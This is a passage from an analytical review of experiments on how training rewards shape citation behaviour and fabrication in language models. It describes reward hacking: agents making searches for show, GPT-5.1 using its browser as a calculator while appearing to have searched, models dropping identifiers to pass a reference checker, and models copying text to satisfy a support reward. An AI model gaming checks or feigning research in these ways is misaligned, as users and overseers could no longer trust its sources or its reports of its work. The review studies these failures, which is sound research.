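Ignorance and pretraining explain why a remembered reference is often false, but the reward may still play a role, because it would explain why the model gives the reference anyway. The number of fabrications per answer is the number of citations multiplied by the fraction that are fabricated. If a model gives 0.2 citations per answer and half are fabricated, it produces 0.1 fabrications per answer. If training raises the number of citations to one per answer and half are still fabricated, it produces 0.5. The extra fabrications require both the extra citations and the missing knowledge, so it makes little sense to attribute a percentage of them to each cause.

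Imitation and obedience are more serious alternatives because they can also explain why a model cites more. Either could fully explain a particular model's bad citations without the reward, but only if the developer didn't favour answers with citations when choosing the examples or scoring how well the model followed instructions. Guessing encouraged by benchmark grading could also explain them without a citation reward, though the cause would still be a reward. Reinforcement learning for reasoning is the weakest alternative, since the evidence on factual errors is mixed and its usual rewards don't favour citations.

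## What happens when the reward is changed

Experiments in which researchers choose the reward give better evidence of cause than comparisons of a model's saved copies. Each training stage changes many things at once, so those comparisons can't show which change affected the citations. In the experiments below, the reward depends on how many citations an answer has, whether the sources exist, or whether they support the text. Most of the trained models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to large commercial models.

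### Counting citations

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward that ignored whether the answer was right. A program counted the citations, legal terms and words in each response, and the reward was

1.0c + 0.7j + 0.3w,

where *c*, *j* and *w* are the scores for citations, jargon and words. The program measured each count in standard deviations from the untrained model's average and capped the result at 3. It looked nothing up, so an invented case earned as much as a real one.

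Sahoo and Shenk trained the model using GRPO, with eight responses to each of 476 questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests. They then tested it on 320 other questions.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations per response | 0.056 | 0.609 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.094 | 1.075 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |
| Responses with a yes or no in the required format | 90.0% | 10.9% |
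| Correct responses | 50.0% | 7.2% |

Citations rose about elevenfold. Longer responses explain little of the increase, since at the old rate a 193-word response would have contained only 0.1 citations. The reward for jargon may explain some of it, because text full of legal terms tends to cite cases. Sahoo and Shenk did not train a version without the citation reward to test this. Even so, the increase is fairly direct evidence that rewarding citations makes a model cite more.

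Sahoo and Shenk's main finding is that the model mostly stopped answering the questions. Before training, it was right half the time, no better than guessing. Afterward, it was right 7% of the time, almost entirely because it rarely gave a yes or no. They call this strategic abstention and prove that, under a reward like theirs, a model that never answers can do at least as well as one that does. An essay earns the same reward with or without a verdict at the end, and a bare "Answer: Yes" earns much less.

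But the proof shows only that leaving out the verdict isn't penalized, and the 256-token limit on responses may be a simpler explanation for most of the collapse. The prompt instructed the model to put its verdict last, but the length reward kept rising up to about 308 words, which don't fit in 256 tokens. In the second half of training, responses averaged 250 tokens, so many probably reached the limit before the verdict.

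The size of the reward also supports this explanation. Each standard deviation of length, about 67 words, earned 0.3 points, so replacing a two-word verdict with two more words of essay would gain less than 0.01 points, a very weak incentive to avoid a verdict on purpose. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't yet tell whether the model learned to abstain or ran out of space, and that a test with a higher limit would settle it.

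When the trained model gave a verdict, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 56% before training. This result is based on about 35 answers. On a smaller set of 84 questions, the model gave only five verdicts, and one was right. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the model's legal reasoning got better or worse.

The results provide even less evidence about invented citations. A program searched the trained model's responses to the 84 questions and found twelve mentions of eight different case names. "Boxx v. Long" appeared five times. "Bowers v. Hardy" looks like a garbled version of Bowers v. Hardwick, a real Supreme Court case. All twelve mentions passed a structural check, but for a bare case name the check only requires each party's name to have at least three letters.

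The average structural score after training was just 0.107, but most responses had no citation and so scored zero. Sahoo and Shenk therefore warn against taking the score to mean that about nine in ten citations were bad. Some of the odd case names may come from the program that extracted them, which kept one capitalized word for each party. "States v. Scott" is presumably United States v. Scott, and "Shoe v. Washington" is probably International Shoe Co. v. Washington. Sahoo and Shenk did not look the names up in a case database. Their experiment comes closest to the unchecked citation reward at issue here, but it does not show how many of the added citations were invented.

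The recommended changes are to count only citations that a case-law database can find, ask for the verdict first, and cap the length reward below the space available.

### Searching without using the results

A research agent can also make a search for show. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, call this *tool-call hacking*. Developers typically train such agents with a reward of the form

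R = λ × (format score) + (1 − λ) × (answer score),

where the format score covers things like well-formed search requests, the answer score covers the correctness of the final answer, and λ sets the balance. Neither score depends on whether the agent used what the search returned. An agent that remembers the answer could run any search, ignore the results and earn the full reward. If it then cited the pages it had found, the sources would be real but might not support the answer.

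Ma and colleagues describe two signs of this behaviour. The first is that the agent keeps using the same tool, which they measure by entropy. Entropy is 1 when an agent uses all its tools equally and 0 when it uses only one. It fell during the training of DeepResearcher, an earlier agent trained with format and answer rewards. This is weak evidence by itself, since an agent may settle on one tool because that tool works best. The second sign, which is stronger evidence, is that the agent's reasoning and answer stay the same when someone changes the content of the search results.

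To prevent this, Ma and colleagues require the agent to answer "yes" or "no" after each search to whether the results were helpful and, if "yes", to cite the ID numbers of the passages it will use. A program then awards +1 if the output is well formed, every cited number appears in the results, and the agent cites at least one passage after a "yes" and none after a "no". Otherwise it awards −1. An agent could still get +1 every time without reading the results, by always answering "yes" and citing the first passage.

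A second reward is meant to catch this. The training program damages the passage that the agent called helpful and measures how far the agent's probability of saying "helpful" falls. If it falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the agent earns 0.6. If it stays at 0.9, the agent earns nothing, because it probably wasn't relying on the passage's content. A third reward compares the final answer with the retrieved evidence. With these rewards, the entropy settled at a moderate level, which Ma and colleagues interpret as the agent learning to match the tool to the task.

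#### GPT-5.1's calculator

OpenAI found that one of its commercial models, GPT-5.1, used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, who report this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call it "calculator hacking" and classify it as a new form of reward hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists the behaviour as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations" and groups it with deceptive behaviours. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) write in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that the model had learned to invoke search superficially.

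These accounts attribute the behaviour to reward hacking but don't identify the reward. Training may have rewarded the model for using the browser and counted typing a sum into it as use. The system card's name for the behaviour suggests that the model may instead have been avoiding a penalty for bad citations, since a sum returns no page that needs a citation. The behaviour would result from rewarding the appearance of research without checking it in the first case, and would be a side effect of checking citations in the second.

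The behaviour was rare but continued after GPT-5.1. In samples of ChatGPT conversations, Williams and colleagues found it in 11 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5.2 and 35 of every 100,000 from GPT-5.4. Before looking at the GPT-5.4 conversations, they had used a simulation to predict a rate of 1.7 per 100,000. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product. GPT-5.4 misstated what a tool had returned, or invented a result, about six times as often, in 207 of every 100,000 responses. An AI grader classified the responses, so the exact rates are uncertain.

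### Checking that references exist

Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, used a reward that depended on whether each reference was real. He trained Llama 3.1 8B, in its instruction-tuned version, to answer medical questions with references from memory. A program looked the references up in Crossref and another scholarly index, OpenAlex, and calculated

R = (real − 2 × invented) / (all references) − 0.1 × (share of sentences without a citation).

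An answer with no references scored −1. Goyal trained the model with GRPO on 1,479 questions about COVID-19, then tested it on 40 other medical questions, with four answers per question.

| Training step | References per answer | Share invented | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2 | 85.5% | −1.56 |
| 750 | 7.7 | 76.7% | −1.31 |
| 1,479 | 7.7 | 79.7% | −1.41 |

The model did best after 750 steps, when it gave 287 real references in its 160 test answers, up from 168. But the number of invented references fell only from about 990 to 945, or from 6.2 per answer to 5.9.

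The improvement is probably real. The average reward rose on 30 of the 40 questions, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand tries if each question's reward were equally likely to rise or fall. The size of the gain is less certain because Goyal picked the best checkpoint using the same 40 questions he reports the result on. The rate had gradually risen again by the end of training.

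Greater knowledge reduced fabrication more than the reward did. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which had none of this training, invented 68.5% of its references on the same questions. Goyal didn't have enough computing power to train that model too.

#### What the model learned to leave out

The share of references with a DOI, a digital identifier that leads to a specific paper, fell from 54% to 14%. Goyal attributes this to the checker, which could fail an otherwise correct reference if its DOI led to a different paper, but could pass a reference without a DOI on its title, authors and year. In one answer about irritable bowel syndrome, the untrained model gave eight references with DOIs, several of which belonged to other papers. The trained model gave nine references without DOIs, and five were correct, compared with two from the untrained model.

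Part of the measured improvement may therefore come from omitting wrong identifiers, not from recalling more real papers. A reference with no DOI is better than one with a wrong DOI, which sends the reader to an unrelated paper, but it is harder to check than one with the right DOI.

The checker has other gaps that training could exploit. It scores a possible match by the formula

(2t + a)/3 + y + 0.3j,

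where *t*, *a* and *j* are the similarity of the title, authors and journal on a scale of 0 to 100, and *y* is a bonus of up to 40 for the right year. A score of 70 is enough to pass, provided the title is similar enough. A perfect title with completely wrong authors gets 67 points, and the correct year takes it to 107. The program would therefore accept a real title joined to another paper's authors. In a test on 47 references, the checker accepted no fakes, but since it accepted 35 of the 47, at most 12 could have been fake. Goyal doesn't report whether this kind of mismatch became more common during training.

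#### Why the model kept citing

The reward has an odd feature that helps show what training can and can't do. If a share *v* of an answer's references are real, and we ignore the small deduction for uncited sentences, the answer scores

v − 2(1 − v) = 3v − 2.

An answer with no references scores −1, so citing raises the score only when more than a third of the references are real. The untrained model's references were real 14.5% of the time, for a score of about −1.57, and the best trained model's were real 23.3% of the time, for a score of about −1.30. Both models would have scored higher on average by citing nothing.

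Goyal gave answers without references a score of −1 so that the model could not avoid penalties by leaving references out. For a model this unreliable, −1 was not low enough. An answer without references would usually have scored above the others in its group, and GRPO would then have made such answers more likely. Yet the model kept giving more than seven references per answer. Presumably it hardly ever left them all out during training, perhaps because the prompt asked for them.

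The model also missed a less drastic way to score well, which was to list only the papers it was surest of. The formula averages over references, so an answer with one real reference scores almost +1, while an answer with that reference and six fakes scores about −1.57. Some answers did score well this way before training, when three of the 160 had a positive reward and averaged 2.5 references. After 750 steps, four had a positive reward and averaged 7.5 references. Goyal takes this increase as strong evidence that the model wasn't gaming the reward, but a comparison of so few answers shows very little.

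His other checks are more convincing. The model didn't start reusing the same references across questions, repeating them within an answer or attaching many to one sentence. The clearest change was among answers with the lowest reward, whose references were all invented. Their share fell from 39% to 28%.

Training therefore improved the strategy the model started with and never reached the most profitable one, a known limit of the three-option calculation.

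#### Famous papers on the wrong topic

The checker didn't test whether a paper was relevant, so the safest paper for the model to cite was one it could recall accurately. Mentions of the *New England Journal of Medicine* rose from 68 to 89 across the 160 answers. This often helped. On a cancer question, for example, the trained model cited the main immunotherapy trials.

The trained model did worse than the untrained model on a question about how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes. The untrained model had cited a study whose title was on exactly that topic, while the trained model cited better-known research on cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. Such drift is to be expected when a reward checks only that references exist.

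One example can't show how common the drift was, and Goyal didn't count irrelevant citations before and after training. The example also doesn't clearly show that irrelevant citations raised the reward, because the average reward fell more on this question than on any other. The model may have learned a general habit of citing famous research and applied it even where it didn't raise the reward.

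### Checking that sources support the answer

A model given documents in its input can copy real references, and the reward can depend on how it uses them. Sim and colleagues rewarded correct statements, giving more for a supporting citation and less for a wrong one. They trained first on 300 questions that the documents could answer, then on 3,000 questions, half of which the documents couldn't answer. The second stage added a reward for refusing the unanswerable questions.

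In the second stage, a refusal earned about 1 point if the documents held no answer and nothing if they did. If the documents held an answer, answering earned 0.5 points, plus up to 1 more for a correct, well-cited statement. A model that can cite well therefore earns more on average by answering when the chance that the documents hold an answer is above 40%. For a model that would get the statement wrong, the threshold is 67%.

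The best test is ExpertQA, a set of questions that Sim and colleagues did not use in training. The table shows results for three models, each in the version that reasons before answering. The citation score runs from 0 to 100 and combines precision and recall.

| Model | Measure | Before | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Citation score | 40.8 | 50.0 | 52.3 |
| | Questions answered | 82% | 94% | 69% |
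| Qwen3-8B | Citation score | 42.7 | 50.8 | 57.1 |
| | Questions answered | 83% | 99% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Citation score | 23.5 | 28.5 | 39.4 |
| | Questions answered | 98% | 98% | 45% |

After the first stage, the models cited better and answered at least as many questions as before, so the improvement didn't come just from skipping hard questions. The second stage improved citations further, but the models also refused much more often. Much of this later gain may come from leaving out answers that the documents couldn't support, which the reward was designed to encourage.

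The same method worked less well on versions of the models that answer without reasoning first. After both stages, Qwen3-8B's citation score on ExpertQA rose from 54 to 83, but the share of questions it answered fell from 99% to 29%. Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B kept answering nearly every question, and their citation scores fell slightly. Llama also answered every question in the three main tests, including the 793 of 1,000 ELI5 questions that could not be answered from the documents.

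The reward also scores citations only on statements that contain the expected answer, so a model could attach an irrelevant source to any other sentence without losing reward. Sim and colleagues measured citation quality over the whole answer, so such citations would affect their scores, but the researchers don't report whether errors became concentrated in the sentences that earned no reward.

Sim and colleagues also applied the method to models that had already imitated well-cited answers from GPT-4. Citation scores rose by an average of 2.4%, while answer correctness fell by 6.2%. They suggest that the strict reward led these models to give one or two safe answers when the documents contained more.

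#### Copying to pass the check

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, found that a reward for support can make answers much less useful. Their basic reward is the share of an answer's sentences that a checking model judges supported by the retrieved passages. Like a support check on citations, it tests whether the source supports the text, but it ignores citation marks.

The easiest way to write a supported sentence is to copy it from a passage. When people labeled one set of AI answers, they found that 12.2% of the sentences the models wrote themselves were unsupported, compared with 1.9% of the copied ones. At those rates, about 8% of an answer's sentences would be unsupported if the model copied 40% of them, and about 3% if it copied 90%, even though the model would be no better at writing supported sentences of its own.

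Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward in several ways and tested it on ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers. In the table, an empty sentence is one the checker would accept given only the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

| Training | Supported sentences | Copied text | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Answer accuracy |
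|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with a penalty for drifting from the starting model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| DPO | 94.6% | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8% |

With GRPO, the model brought the reward close to its maximum by writing 14-word answers that were mostly copied. A penalty for drifting from the starting model kept the amount of copying near its original level, but the model refused more often and wrote more empty sentences. A penalty for copying cut the copied text to 12%, but the model then refused to answer almost two-thirds of the questions. Every form of training raised the share of supported sentences but made the answers less accurate.

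A reader can easily check a copied sentence against its source, and copying isn't strictly a citation failure. But it makes the answer less informative and leaves more of the user's question unanswered. Bing Chat showed a similar trade-off in the 2023 test of search engines, but Pham and colleagues produced it within one model through training.

They trace part of the problem to GRPO giving one score to a whole answer. If an answer scores well, training makes all its sentences more likely, including the copied and empty ones. GRPO therefore barely distinguishes copied sentences from supported ones that the model wrote itself. Among the sentences whose probability training would change, it would raise the probability of 72% of the copied ones and 75.5% of the supported ones.

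One solution is to score each sentence separately. A sentence earns credit only if the passages support it, the model hasn't copied it, and it says more than the question does. Training then compares each sentence with all the others the model wrote for that question. Across four models and five test sets, this cut the median rate of unsupported sentences by 38% and raised the number of supported ones by 46%, counting only sentences the models hadn't copied. Human annotators confirmed the drop in unsupported sentences.

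The most successful reward in these experiments made answers better supported, but two AI judges rated those answers about as good overall as the untrained models' answers. The judges rated them better than answers from the other training methods.

### Comparing the checks

| Experiment | What the reward checked | What improved | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sahoo and Shenk | Number of citations, legal terms and words | Nothing clearly; citations rose from 0.056 to 0.609 per response | 89% of responses had no properly formatted verdict; the share of invented cases is unknown |
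| Ma and colleagues | Whether cited passages were in the search results and affected the agent's judgment, and whether the answer matched the evidence | Tool use stayed varied | The check on passage numbers alone would accept any retrieved passage |
| Goyal | Whether references exist | Invented share fell from 85.5% to 76.7% | About six invented references per answer; some famous but off-topic papers |
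| Sim and colleagues | Correctness, support for correct statements, and refusal | Citation scores of reasoning models rose by 12 to 16 points on ExpertQA | Two of three models without reasoning cited slightly worse and answered nearly everything |
| Pham and colleagues, basic reward with GRPO | Share of sentences with support | Supported sentences rose from 87% to 99% | Very short, mostly copied answers with lower accuracy |
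| Pham and colleagues, sentence credit | Support for sentences that are original and informative | 38% lower median rate of unsupported original sentences | AI judges found the answers no better than before training |

As the checks in the table get stricter, the failure changes from invented sources to irrelevant ones, and then to unhelpful answers. The stricter checks may have caused this shift, which would fit the prediction that training pushes failures toward what the reward doesn't check. But the experiments also used different models and tasks, and the task alone could explain much of the pattern. Goyal's model cited from memory, so it had many chances to invent references. The models of Sim and colleagues and Pham and colleagues were given documents to cite, so they had little need to invent references.

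None of these experiments compares rewards that count references, look them up, and read them, using the same model and questions. Pham and colleagues come closest, since they trained the same models on the same questions with several rewards. But all of those rewards included a support check, and their most successful method also changed how training assigns credit to sentences. Goyal did not test a version that rewarded references without looking them up, so the experiment can't show how much fabrication such a reward would have added.

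A direct test would train three copies of one model on the same questions. The first would earn points for each reference, the second for each reference that exists, and the third for each reference that supports its statement. If rewarding references without checking them causes fabrication, the first copy should produce more invented references per answer than it did before training, and more than the other two.
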